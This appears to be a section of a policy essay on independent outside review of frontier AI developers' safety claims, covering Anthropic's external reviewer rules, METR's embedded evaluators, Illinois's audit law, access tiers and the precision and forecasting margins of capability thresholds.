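### Who could be the outside judge

Nobody yet has the powers of the judge in the example. Anthropic's rules for external review come closest on independence. Besides banning financial interests, they bar reviewers from having close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, and reviewers' revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board getting it, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The company also commissions a yearly outside check,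 which covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

Outside review does not make all the evidence public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 risk report relied heavily on Anthropic's internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. METR tries to indicate where this evidence affected its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on those points, but that is better than having to trust the company selling the model.

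Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and from January 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements. The company may redact the report before sending it to the state, and the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. The developer chooses the auditor, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither may have a financial interest in the other.

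An auditor can check compliance much more thoroughly if the framework is precise. With "significantly help", the auditor can confirm that the right people met and reached a verdict. With the combined version, the auditor can also check whether the company registered its trial, used the right baseline and calculated the interval correctly. Neither wording would let the auditor decide that 1.5 was the wrong trigger.

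Embedded evaluators get closer to the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive promised them on 12 September 2026, and six days later the company announced a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

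Control over publication was the main dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

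Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedding evaluators.

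Access for the weapons thresholds is more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of the company's three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its judgment on whether a model would "significantly help" someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

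Even evaluators who can publish freely depend on being invited back. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only publish.

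What a judge can know is also limited by the science, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, thinks is too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. The judge in the example only has to check a specific claim about a trial and compare a model with a description. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work in this way, by verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. An evaluator can falsify the claim "the ratio is below 1.5", but few people would agree on what falsifies "the help is not significant".

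### Length and forecasts

Combined thresholds are longer and harder to explain. Anthropic's sentence has 32 words, and a journalist or a board member can remember roughly what it means. The combined version needs eight decisions, and a company with four thresholds would have to make them four times. A developer can also quietly weaken any of them. For example, replacing the 2023 baseline model with one from 2025 would make the threshold much harder to cross without changing the headline ratio of 2. AI developers could copy aviation regulators and keep the numbers in separate guidance, as long as they published changes to the guidance as prominently as changes to the rule.

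The safety margin is harder to defend because it depends on a forecast. The trigger of 1.5 in the example leaves enough margin only if uplift grows by no more than a third before the next trial. When Anthropic reviewed its policy in October 2024, it admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", though it thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

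That forecast could easily be wrong. Suppose a company releases two new models in about eight months, the time the 2025 laboratory trial took to produce results. If each model raises uplift by 20%, uplift grows by a factor of 1.44, so a company that wants to act before uplift reaches 2 needs a trigger of about 1.39. If each raises it by 40%, uplift grows by a factor of 1.96 and the trigger falls to 1.02, so a model that helped novices even slightly would need safeguards.

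A company that leaves out the margin is still making a forecast, because it assumes that uplift will not grow between trials. It can shorten the period it must forecast by giving each new model a smaller trial on the same tasks. The growth measured between those trials would also give it a better basis for choosing the next margin than it had in 2024.
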